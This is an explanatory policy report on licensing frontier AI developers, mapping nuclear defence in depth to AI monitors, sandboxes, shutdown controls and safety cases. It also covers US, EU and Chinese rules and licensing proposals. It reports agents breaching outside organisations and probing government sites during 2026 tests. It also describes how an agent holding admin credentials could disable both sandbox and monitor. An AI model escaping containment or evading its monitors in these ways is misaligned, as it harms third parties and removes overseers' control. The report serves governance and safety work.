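# Layered safety requirements and binding licence conditions for frontier AI developers

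## What are licence conditions, and what is defence in depth?

A licence is a legal document in which a public authority permits a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids. Licence conditions are the binding duties that come with it, and a holder who breaks them can lose the licence. Governments license reactors, airlines and banks, usually because the activity is useful but a serious failure would hurt people who had no say in it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly work without a licence, and people disagree about whether they should need one. Much of the vocabulary in that debate comes from nuclear power, which British regulators have licensed since the early 1960s.

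Defence in depth is an engineering principle that many nuclear licence conditions put into practice. It calls for successive layers of protection, arranged so that no single failure causes an accident.

### The licence and its conditions

The draft *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026) describes licence conditions as legally binding requirements specific to one licence, which the regulator uses to supplement the general regulations or make them more precise. The draft revises a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. Conditions can cover operating limits, modifications, staffing, security and much else, including emergency planning and procedures, so readiness for an accident is an ordinary subject for a condition.

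In Britain, for example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. According to its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), Parliament requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, both in normal running and in an emergency. Licences typically carry the same 36 standard conditions, and ONR may vary or revoke any of them at any time. Each licence covers one named company at one defined site. The company cannot transfer it, and a change of ownership requires a new licence.

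Several other instruments can hold a company to a safety measure. They differ in who controls the text and in what a breach costs.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can change it | What the company can lose on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The regulator, under powers from a statute | The regulator, within those powers | The permission itself, besides any penalty in law |
| Statute that applies to everyone | The legislature | The legislature | Money or, for some offences, liberty; usually not the right to stay in business |
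| Regulator's order | The regulator, to one company about one problem | The regulator, or a court on appeal | Penalties for disobedience; the order may itself halt an activity |
| Contract | The parties | The parties, by agreement | Damages, or the contract |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | The company, alone | Reputation, unless some law or contract makes the promise enforceable |

The rows overlap in practice. British nuclear operators must obey the general health and safety statute as well as their licences. The conditions also give ONR powers to issue directions and consents, so the legal basis for an order is often a condition. One of these powers lets ONR set a hold point, a stage that the operator may not pass without the regulator's consent. Unlike a fine or a claim for damages, a hold point applies before harm occurs.

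Losing a licence does not end the holder's duties. Under the IAEA draft, the former operator remains responsible for safety until the regulator releases it from that duty, since a reactor stays radioactive after its licence is gone. The same would have to hold for AI, because a developer that lost its licence would still have the trained model, and somebody would have to guard it.

Most AI risk management now falls in the bottom row of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which sets out how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Where the practices are still voluntary, outsiders have little evidence of whether companies follow them. There are no standardised external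 audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

### Five levels of protection

The standard account of defence in depth comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA. Early reactor designers generally worked with three levels: cautious design, control of operation, and engineered systems for the accidents they had foreseen. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led the industry to plan for accidents that get past all three as well. The resulting scheme, set out in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), has five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. This section gives an AI counterpart after each level.

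1. **Prevent deviations.** Conservative design and high quality in construction and operation keep abnormal events rare. In AI: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and giving an agent (a model that acts through software tools) no more access than its task needs.
2. **Detect and correct them.** Control systems and surveillance catch abnormal operation early. In AI: monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and pause it when it strays.
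3. **Control accidents.** Engineered safety features and accident procedures deal with the accidents that the designers planned for. In AI: a sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment, that holds even when the agent tries to leave it.
4. **Limit severe accidents.** Further measures and trained staff stop a worse accident from progressing and reduce its consequences. In AI: stopping every running copy of the agent and replacing the passwords and keys it may have taken.
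5. **Respond off site.** Emergency services protect the public from what has escaped. In AI: warning the owners of affected systems and the authorities, and helping them to remove whatever the agent left behind.

The pairing is an analogy. Bengio and colleagues catalogue technical safeguards for AI, but they sort them by stage of development and use, not by these levels. Most of the safeguards would fall in the first three levels. The catalogue has none for shutting down a fleet of agents or recovering after one has escaped, which would belong to level 4. Level 5 extends beyond the developer. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly states that defence in depth against AI misuse will include controls outside the model, for instance on the materials an attacker would need.

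The nuclear scheme gives priority to prevention because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions, but the later levels are still required. The IAEA advisory group says a plant may not keep running without one element of its defences just because the others still work. On this principle, an AI developer whose shutdown system was out of order could not justify continuing to operate by citing its working monitors.

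Defence in depth depends on the levels failing for different reasons. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in every 100 occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If one in ten of those failures instead has a cause that disables both safeguards, they fail together about once in 925 occasions, nearly eleven times as often. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Fire, flood and earthquake are the usual nuclear examples, since any of them can start an accident and also wreck the equipment for coping with it.

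In AI, the shared cause of failure may be harder to see. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots, and an agent that obtains an administrator's password may be able to switch off both the sandbox and the alarm. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the first report, presents layering as the remedy for individually flawed safeguards. That remedy depends on the safeguards failing independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that redundant techniques can cut the chance of failure dramatically, but that the gain shrinks as their failures become correlated. A licence condition would therefore have to require evidence that the layers are independent, as well as a given number of them.

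### Safety significance and the graded approach

Safety significance is how much the risk of serious harm rises if a given safeguard, procedure or change fails. The nuclear industry can put rough numbers on it. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) restates the advisory group's aims for new plants: a chance of severe core damage below about 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, and a chance of a major release at least ten times lower. Whatever provides that last factor of ten has high safety significance, because its failure would make a major release ten times more likely, even though the plant might run as before. The group adds that much smaller probabilities would be difficult to validate. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. For now, the significance of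 an AI safeguard therefore has to be judged mainly by what could happen if it failed.

The graded approach matches regulation to risk, so the depth of analysis, the paperwork, the staffing and the frequency of inspection all rise with the possible consequences. In the IAEA draft, for example, a plant's operator sorts each proposed modification by its safety significance and submits the significant ones to the regulator for approval. The regulator regularly inspects how the operator does this sorting. By analogy, an AI developer might log a change to a chatbot's tone but need consent before giving an agent open access to the internet. However, the IAEA advisory group warns designers of small reactors against thinking that they can "eliminate" a level of defence. They may instead show that a simpler measure achieves the level's purpose, but that claim needs its own analysis.

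### Prescriptive rules, goals and safety cases

A regulator can write the same duty as a prescriptive rule or a goal-setting rule. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure the licensee must take. A hypothetical example is a requirement that the developer keep a switch that cuts all outgoing network traffic from its agents within 60 seconds, and test it every month. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and lets the licensee choose the means. A hypothetical example is a requirement that the developer be able to stop any agent before it causes serious harm outside the company, and show how it would do so.

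An inspector with a stopwatch can check the first rule, but it may be obsolete within a year, and a company can satisfy it with a switch that the agent has learned to work around. The second rule survives changes in technology but needs a regulator skilled enough to judge whether the licensee's answer is adequate. Most of the standard British nuclear conditions set goals in this way, according to ONR. The IAEA advisory group also leans towards goal-setting for small reactors, because designs vary so widely and prescriptive requirements are harder to grade. The two approaches can be combined. Once ONR formally approves an arrangement that the licensee has devised, the licensee may not alter it without further approval, so the company's own choice of method becomes a fixed rule.

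Under a goal-setting rule, the licensee must show that it has met the goal. In many industries it does this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that using a system in a stated setting carries no unacceptable risk. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

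Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative sketch of a safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results, reports by outside attackers and forecasts of later improvement. The scope includes a margin for further training, beyond which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this form would be sound.

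After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that companies could comply with design rules without thinking through their own hazards. Safety cases spread after this. Critics of safety cases say that an adequate one is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. For more dangerous future AI systems, a more basic problem is that nobody yet knows how to assure their safety reliably. Developers also can't keep arguing that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities once it has them.

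### What "procedures and materials" could mean for AI

Containment here means keeping an AI system within its authorised access and actions, and restoring those limits after a breach. A duty to hold emergency containment procedures and materials requires the company to have them available and working before it needs them. At a power station, the materials include pumps, generators and protective clothing. An AI developer's materials would be mostly software, spare equipment and people.

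The written procedures would specify which signs trigger a response, who may order a shutdown outside working hours, and what to disconnect first. The shutdown and access controls would have to stop every running copy of an agent, cancel its credentials and block its outgoing traffic, and they would have to run on systems the agent cannot alter. The company would need clean backups of code and logs, stored out of the agent's reach, to rebuild its systems with confidence and find out what had happened. Staff would also need a way to talk to each other, to cloud providers and to the owners of affected systems without using the compromised network.

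The other layers depend on trained people. Research on severe reactor accidents found that operators usually have substantial time between the first failure and the point where core damage becomes unavoidable, but the IAEA advisory group says this time is useful only if teams are prepared to use it. The length of the equivalent interval for an AI agent is unclear. It may be short, which would be a reason to automate more of the response.

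These questions became pressing in 2026, when leading laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without authorisation. "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests. "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (OpenAI, August 2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites. According to "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (Associated Press, September 2026), the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Under a licence with a hold point, it would also have needed the regulator's approval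 to resume.

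## What binds frontier AI developers today?

As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction requires companies to get a licence before training or using a frontier model, but several bind developers in other ways. The European Union requires the companies behind the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. China's internet regulator vets AI services before they open to the public. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the main bills in Congress as still under revision.

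Elsewhere the rules are mostly limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews the arrangements that 24 countries had made public by the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed and what it may access, and the same was true of reporting incidents and near misses. Emergency response was among the most evident gaps. The review may miss capacity that governments have not made public, but unpublished rules are unlikely to bind developers.

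| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duty on safeguards | Duty on incidents | Does the developer need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, and secure the model | Track, document and report serious incidents | No, but the Commission can act against a model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
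| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but it must file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclosure filing starts in January 2027, framework duty in January 2028 | As in California, with a yearly outside audit | As in New York | No, but it must file a disclosure statement |
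| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before a public launch | Stop unlawful output, correct the model and report | In practice yes, for public services |

### Who has to ask first?

China comes closest to requiring permission to launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A filing is formally different from a licence, and the Measures cover administrative permits in a separate article. In practice, however, the filing works as a launch permit for public chatbots, because the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, tests a service before accepting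 the filing, and the company must wait for that before launching. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

However, the permit addresses a different hazard. The 2024 technical standard for the assessment is mainly about what a model generates: politically forbidden content, discrimination, and infringements of privacy or intellectual property. A company must keep a bank of test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. Once the service is running, a provider that finds unlawful content must stop it, correct the model and report it. This duty to act would be of little use against an agent that had broken out of its sandbox. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover training or internal deployment.

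Two American states have adopted wording that looks like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains almost the same sentence. Both laws define a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

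In the statement, the developer gives its names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It renews the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if the ownership or the details change. Neither law provides for an official to judge whether the developer is safe and reject the filing. The statement is a form of registration, useful mainly for knowing who is in the business and whom to call.

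Even so, both legislatures have accepted that a company may have to file a statement before it can lawfully operate. To turn registration into licensing, they would also have to require evidence about safety in the statement and give an official the power to reject it. The agencies can already prescribe what information the statement must contain, though nothing in either law suggests that they could use this power to demand a safety case.

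### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes the most demanding general duties. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

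- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents, together with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These are duties to act. A company would breach them if it published an honest plan and then did nothing, or if it faithfully followed an inadequate plan. They are also goal-setting rules, as defined in the previous section. The Act does not mention shutdown controls, clean backups or a trained response team, so a regulator would have to argue that a particular developer could not mitigate its risks adequately without them.

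Much of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must do so another way. In 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. They then develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they have to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withhold or withdraw it. Safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. This process resembles a hold point, except that the developer itself decides whether to proceed and reports its reasoning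 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code is more specific about incidents. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (its numerical parameters) out of the company. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also promise to give their incident processes resources in proportion to the severity of the event. This is the closest thing to a readiness duty in the Code's incident rules, but companies still choose their own equipment and procedures.

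The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine providers that do not comply. These powers are strongest over models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, while the Code refers to risks over the model's whole life. It is therefore unclear how far the duties apply to models that a company tests or uses only internally, although some of the 2026 breaches began with such models.

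South Korea has a similar but shorter law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Read literally, this is a duty to be ready for incidents, but the statute does not define what an adequate system must contain.

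### The American duty to follow one's own plan

California was the first state to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. She signed the amended text on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its annual independent audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois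 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three as versions of one regulatory template.

The template's central provision requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, meaning its protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

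The framework has to cover ten topics. Four of them bear directly on safeguards and containment:

- the mitigations that the developer applies after assessing a model's dangerous capabilities;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

The state laws cover internal use more explicitly than the EU's Act does, but they are much weaker on substance. The Illinois law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York law is a little stricter, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a standard that the measures must meet. On incident response, a company could arguably comply by writing that a committee of senior staff will meet and decide what to do. However, a company that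 writes that it keeps a tested shutdown system for all its agents must actually have one.

The duty to report incidents does not depend on the company's plan. New York and Illinois require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the pseudonymous commentator lockestep1776, argues that a developer subject to both deadlines will meet the shorter one, so California's already has no practical effect. That is probably right for the company's own investigation, but the 72-hour report goes to New York's office, and California may still have to wait for its own.

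A larger limitation is how narrowly New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident. Their definitions cover theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

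The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of these definitions. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can count as a reportable incident only as deception. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but it tested their hacking skills, not their honesty. Lawyers could also argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had done something it failed to notice. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents, fail to stop them from breaking into another company, and still have a reasonable argument that it did not have to report the incident to the state. The reporting sections specify whom to tell and when, but they do not require anyone to contain the agent. They leave the response to the framework.

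Large developers must also send New York and Illinois a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials may learn of a problem this way before it becomes an incident. However, the company is summarising its own assessment, and an AI agent can act within minutes, long before the next quarterly summary is due.

Supporters of the template would answer that it was never meant to prescribe safeguards. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. New York's legislature gives the narrower reason that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks, but not all of them were giving the public consistent and sufficient information.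 On that view, the laws bring the slower companies up to the better ones' practice, which is a reasonable use of a statute. It also means that industry practice largely determines how much protection the public gets.

### How a voluntary framework becomes partly binding

Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly its reputation. The laws make the framework enforceable. The company still writes it, as the leading developers were already doing voluntarily, but must now comply with it and publish it so that outsiders know what the company has promised. If the company departs from the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

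This route doesn't need a regulator with the expertise to write technical rules, and it lets companies update their methods as the science changes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on it, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the company controls the text throughout, which creates two problems.

The law gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to stop any agent within 60 seconds, and another promises to take "appropriate steps". If both take an hour, only the first has clearly broken the law. A careful company's lawyers will notice this, and the next edition of its framework will probably have fewer numbers and vaguer wording.

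The more serious problem is that the developer can change what it promised. In New York and Illinois, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the new version doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. The wording seems to let the developer make the change up to 30 days before telling the public. A British nuclear operator could not change an approved arrangement in this way. Companies under the EU Act can also rewrite their frameworks, but Article 55 still applies to them whatever the new version contains.

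Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of such a rewrite. The company first published the policy in 2023, with a commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy" (Anthropic, April 2026) describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from the company's models. The new version dropped the 2023 pledge, and "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

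Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also pointed out that governments had been slow to act. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

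The argument has merit, because a unilateral pause hurts the company that makes it and its benefit depends on what rivals do. But a promise to pause matters most when the race is close and pausing would hurt the company most, and Anthropic is no longer bound to pause under those conditions. The change does not imply bad faith. Anthropic explained it openly, and a company with good intentions can still find that a promise it made in 2023 looks unwise in 2026. A regulator could have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to weigh the interests of people outside the company.

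SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but it offered little protection. The pledge may never have been legally binding, because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if the pledge had been part of the statutory framework, it would have bound Anthropic only until the company rewrote it, and Anthropic would then have owed the public only a justification. Other developers can likewise write a cautious document for the attorney general and a more ambitious one for everyone else.

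### The White House accord

The newest commitment at federal level is a voluntary accord that has no basis in statute and that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps..." (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

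An auditor and a board committee could still help inside a company, because someone would be responsible for noticing when a safeguard has lapsed. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor could legally leave the accord and would keep its right to train and deploy models.

The state laws offer one way to make these promises binding. They require a developer's framework to cover how it incorporates national standards and industry best practice. A company that wrote the accord's controls into its framework would have to comply with them, at least until it rewrote the framework. The accord is unlikely to displace the state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act, but only if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter.

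## Should frontier developers need a licence?

Outside China, the laws described so far let a developer start work and let the authorities act later if it breaks a duty. Under a licensing system, the developer would first have to satisfy an official that its safeguards were good enough. Supporters argue that some AI accidents could be too large to put right afterwards. Opponents doubt that officials could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and fear that licensing would shield the largest companies from competition.

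### From a tentative idea to a draft charter

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. That summer a group of researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave a fuller rationale in a white paper. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of the paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, describes three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably control how a model behaves once people are using it. A model can also spread, through theft or open publication, to people who could not have afforded to train it.

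All three make punishment after the event less useful, since a fine does not bring back a stolen model. Even so, the white paper presented licensing only as one possible way to enforce safety standards, and left open whether it was warranted or feasible at the time.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, RAND Corporation analyst Smith (2024) worked out how such a regime might operate at each stage. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith warned against licensing the release alone, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training.

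The two senators later introduced a narrower bill that would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before they could be released. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford says that testing before release is important but insufficient, and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong later.

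Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, made the broadest recent proposal on 1 October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act borrows from the licensing of national banks. She has published it as a framework but has not yet introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the rest. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would also need testing in isolated government facilities and then federal approval before release. Inspectors could order a company to trigger its emergency shutdown.

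The charter would go beyond safety by putting union and public-interest representatives on company boards and stopping one company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. It does not define "AI company". Giving the decision to Congress would also expose each approval to lobbying, and a legislature is poorly equipped to examine a safety case.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is modelled on nuclear and biological safety. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and dedicated examiners would work inside the companies. This would put frontier developers under much of the supervision that licensed industries have, and a government could adopt it with or without requiring a licence.

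### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the more specific schemes. It proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and advise governments, into regulators that can grant and withdraw three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | What the applicant or holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
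| Training | Developers | A training run above 10^25 operations | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures for systems that pose unacceptable risks |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Capacity above 10^17 operations per second | Track hardware and verify the identity of customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None stated | Keep modifications within the safety rules; approval is automatic if capabilities do not rise significantly |

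The plans for a training licence must match the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Leading developers promised there to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The licence would make this voluntary commitment a condition of training a model.

The two numerical thresholds differ greatly in reach, because the compute licence applies to sites much smaller than a frontier developer needs. A data centre exactly at the compute threshold of 10^17 operations per second, running at full capacity, would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Finishing the same run in 90 days would take about 13 times the capacity. The low threshold makes it harder for developers to escape notice by splitting a run between several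 sites. But about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, have a peak capacity of roughly 10^17 operations per second, so many universities and ordinary businesses could need a licence.

ControlAI would add four prohibitions, which would apply even below the thresholds:

- no AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- no AI without a safety case for its capabilities of concern;
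- no AI that can escape its designated environment, or reach outside systems to a degree that the regulator considers unsafe;
- no AI that improves or develops other AI systems.

A developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, be required to delete its systems, and face criminal prosecution. A board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI's British version would make the AI Security Institute the regulator.

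The ban on escape is close to a containment duty, and the safety-case requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer. Other parts would be hard to administer. An official would need a test for "surpassing human intelligence", and a literal reading of the last prohibition would forbid developers from using AI to write the software for new models, which they already do routinely. Applicants must present shutdown procedures, but the scheme sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require anyone to test the procedures, so a developer might get its licence with a plan that would fail in an emergency.

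### Drugs and reactors as models

Approval regulation requires a company to get consent before it takes a risky step. Medicines and nuclear reactors are the usual examples, and they suggest different points at which to intervene.

A drug company in the United States needs clearance before it tests a new drug on people. After staged trials, the company submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether it may sell the drug for particular uses. The main decision is about a product and comes just before the product reaches the public. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, is dangerous at its own site from the time it starts running, whether or not it sells any electricity. Nuclear regulators therefore supervise the operator through construction, commissioning and operation, and can set hold points, where work stops until the regulator approves the next step.

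An approved AI model, like an approved medicine, may reach millions of people. But drug trials work by counting effects across many patients, and the worst AI failures may be too rare to appear in a test of reasonable length. Users can also change what a model can do after its release by giving it new tools.

The nuclear model fits the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches better than an FDA for AI does, because they happened during evaluations. An FDA for AI that examined only finished products would have had no authority over those evaluations. For containment, it is more useful to require consent earlier, for example before a developer gives a powerful new agent access to its internal network.

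### Objections and replies

One objection to licensing is regulatory capture. Large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones often cannot, so a licence may protect the companies that already have one. Altman's request for licensing in 2023 made people suspicious for this reason. Smith warns that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of their own industry co-authors "healthy".

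The usual reply is that a high threshold affects only a handful of companies, each of which already spends at least hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. This addresses the worry about start-ups in the case of ControlAI's training licence, but less well for its compute and application licences. It does not address the worry that officials will depend on the industry for information and future jobs. Restrictions on moving between government and industry can reduce this problem. But companies have even more influence without a licence, because under the American state laws they write most of their own safety rules.

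A licensing regulator could lack the expertise to judge applications, because most people who understand frontier models work in companies or universities. Without that expertise, it would either delay every application or approve them all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem in a proposal for compulsory federal testing before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without them. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff and tools to finish its tests on time.

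Licensing mostly just delays the release of models if the regulator cannot recognise the dangerous ones. Suppose that reviewing a model causes a delay that costs $500 million, and that one model in 1,000 would otherwise cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $1 billion per model, so the review is worth its cost only if the regulator catches more than half of the dangerous models. This calculation uses invented numbers, and it leaves out safe models that a regulator wrongly refuses and the extra care that developers take when they expect a review.

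Governments can hire experts, pay contractors and draw on national laboratories, as Smith suggests. They can also start with licence conditions that are easier to check. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable agent will always behave well, but an inspector can ask a developer to shut down every copy of it and check whether the shutdown works. The objection that governments lack expertise is therefore weaker against containment conditions than against a general certificate of safety.

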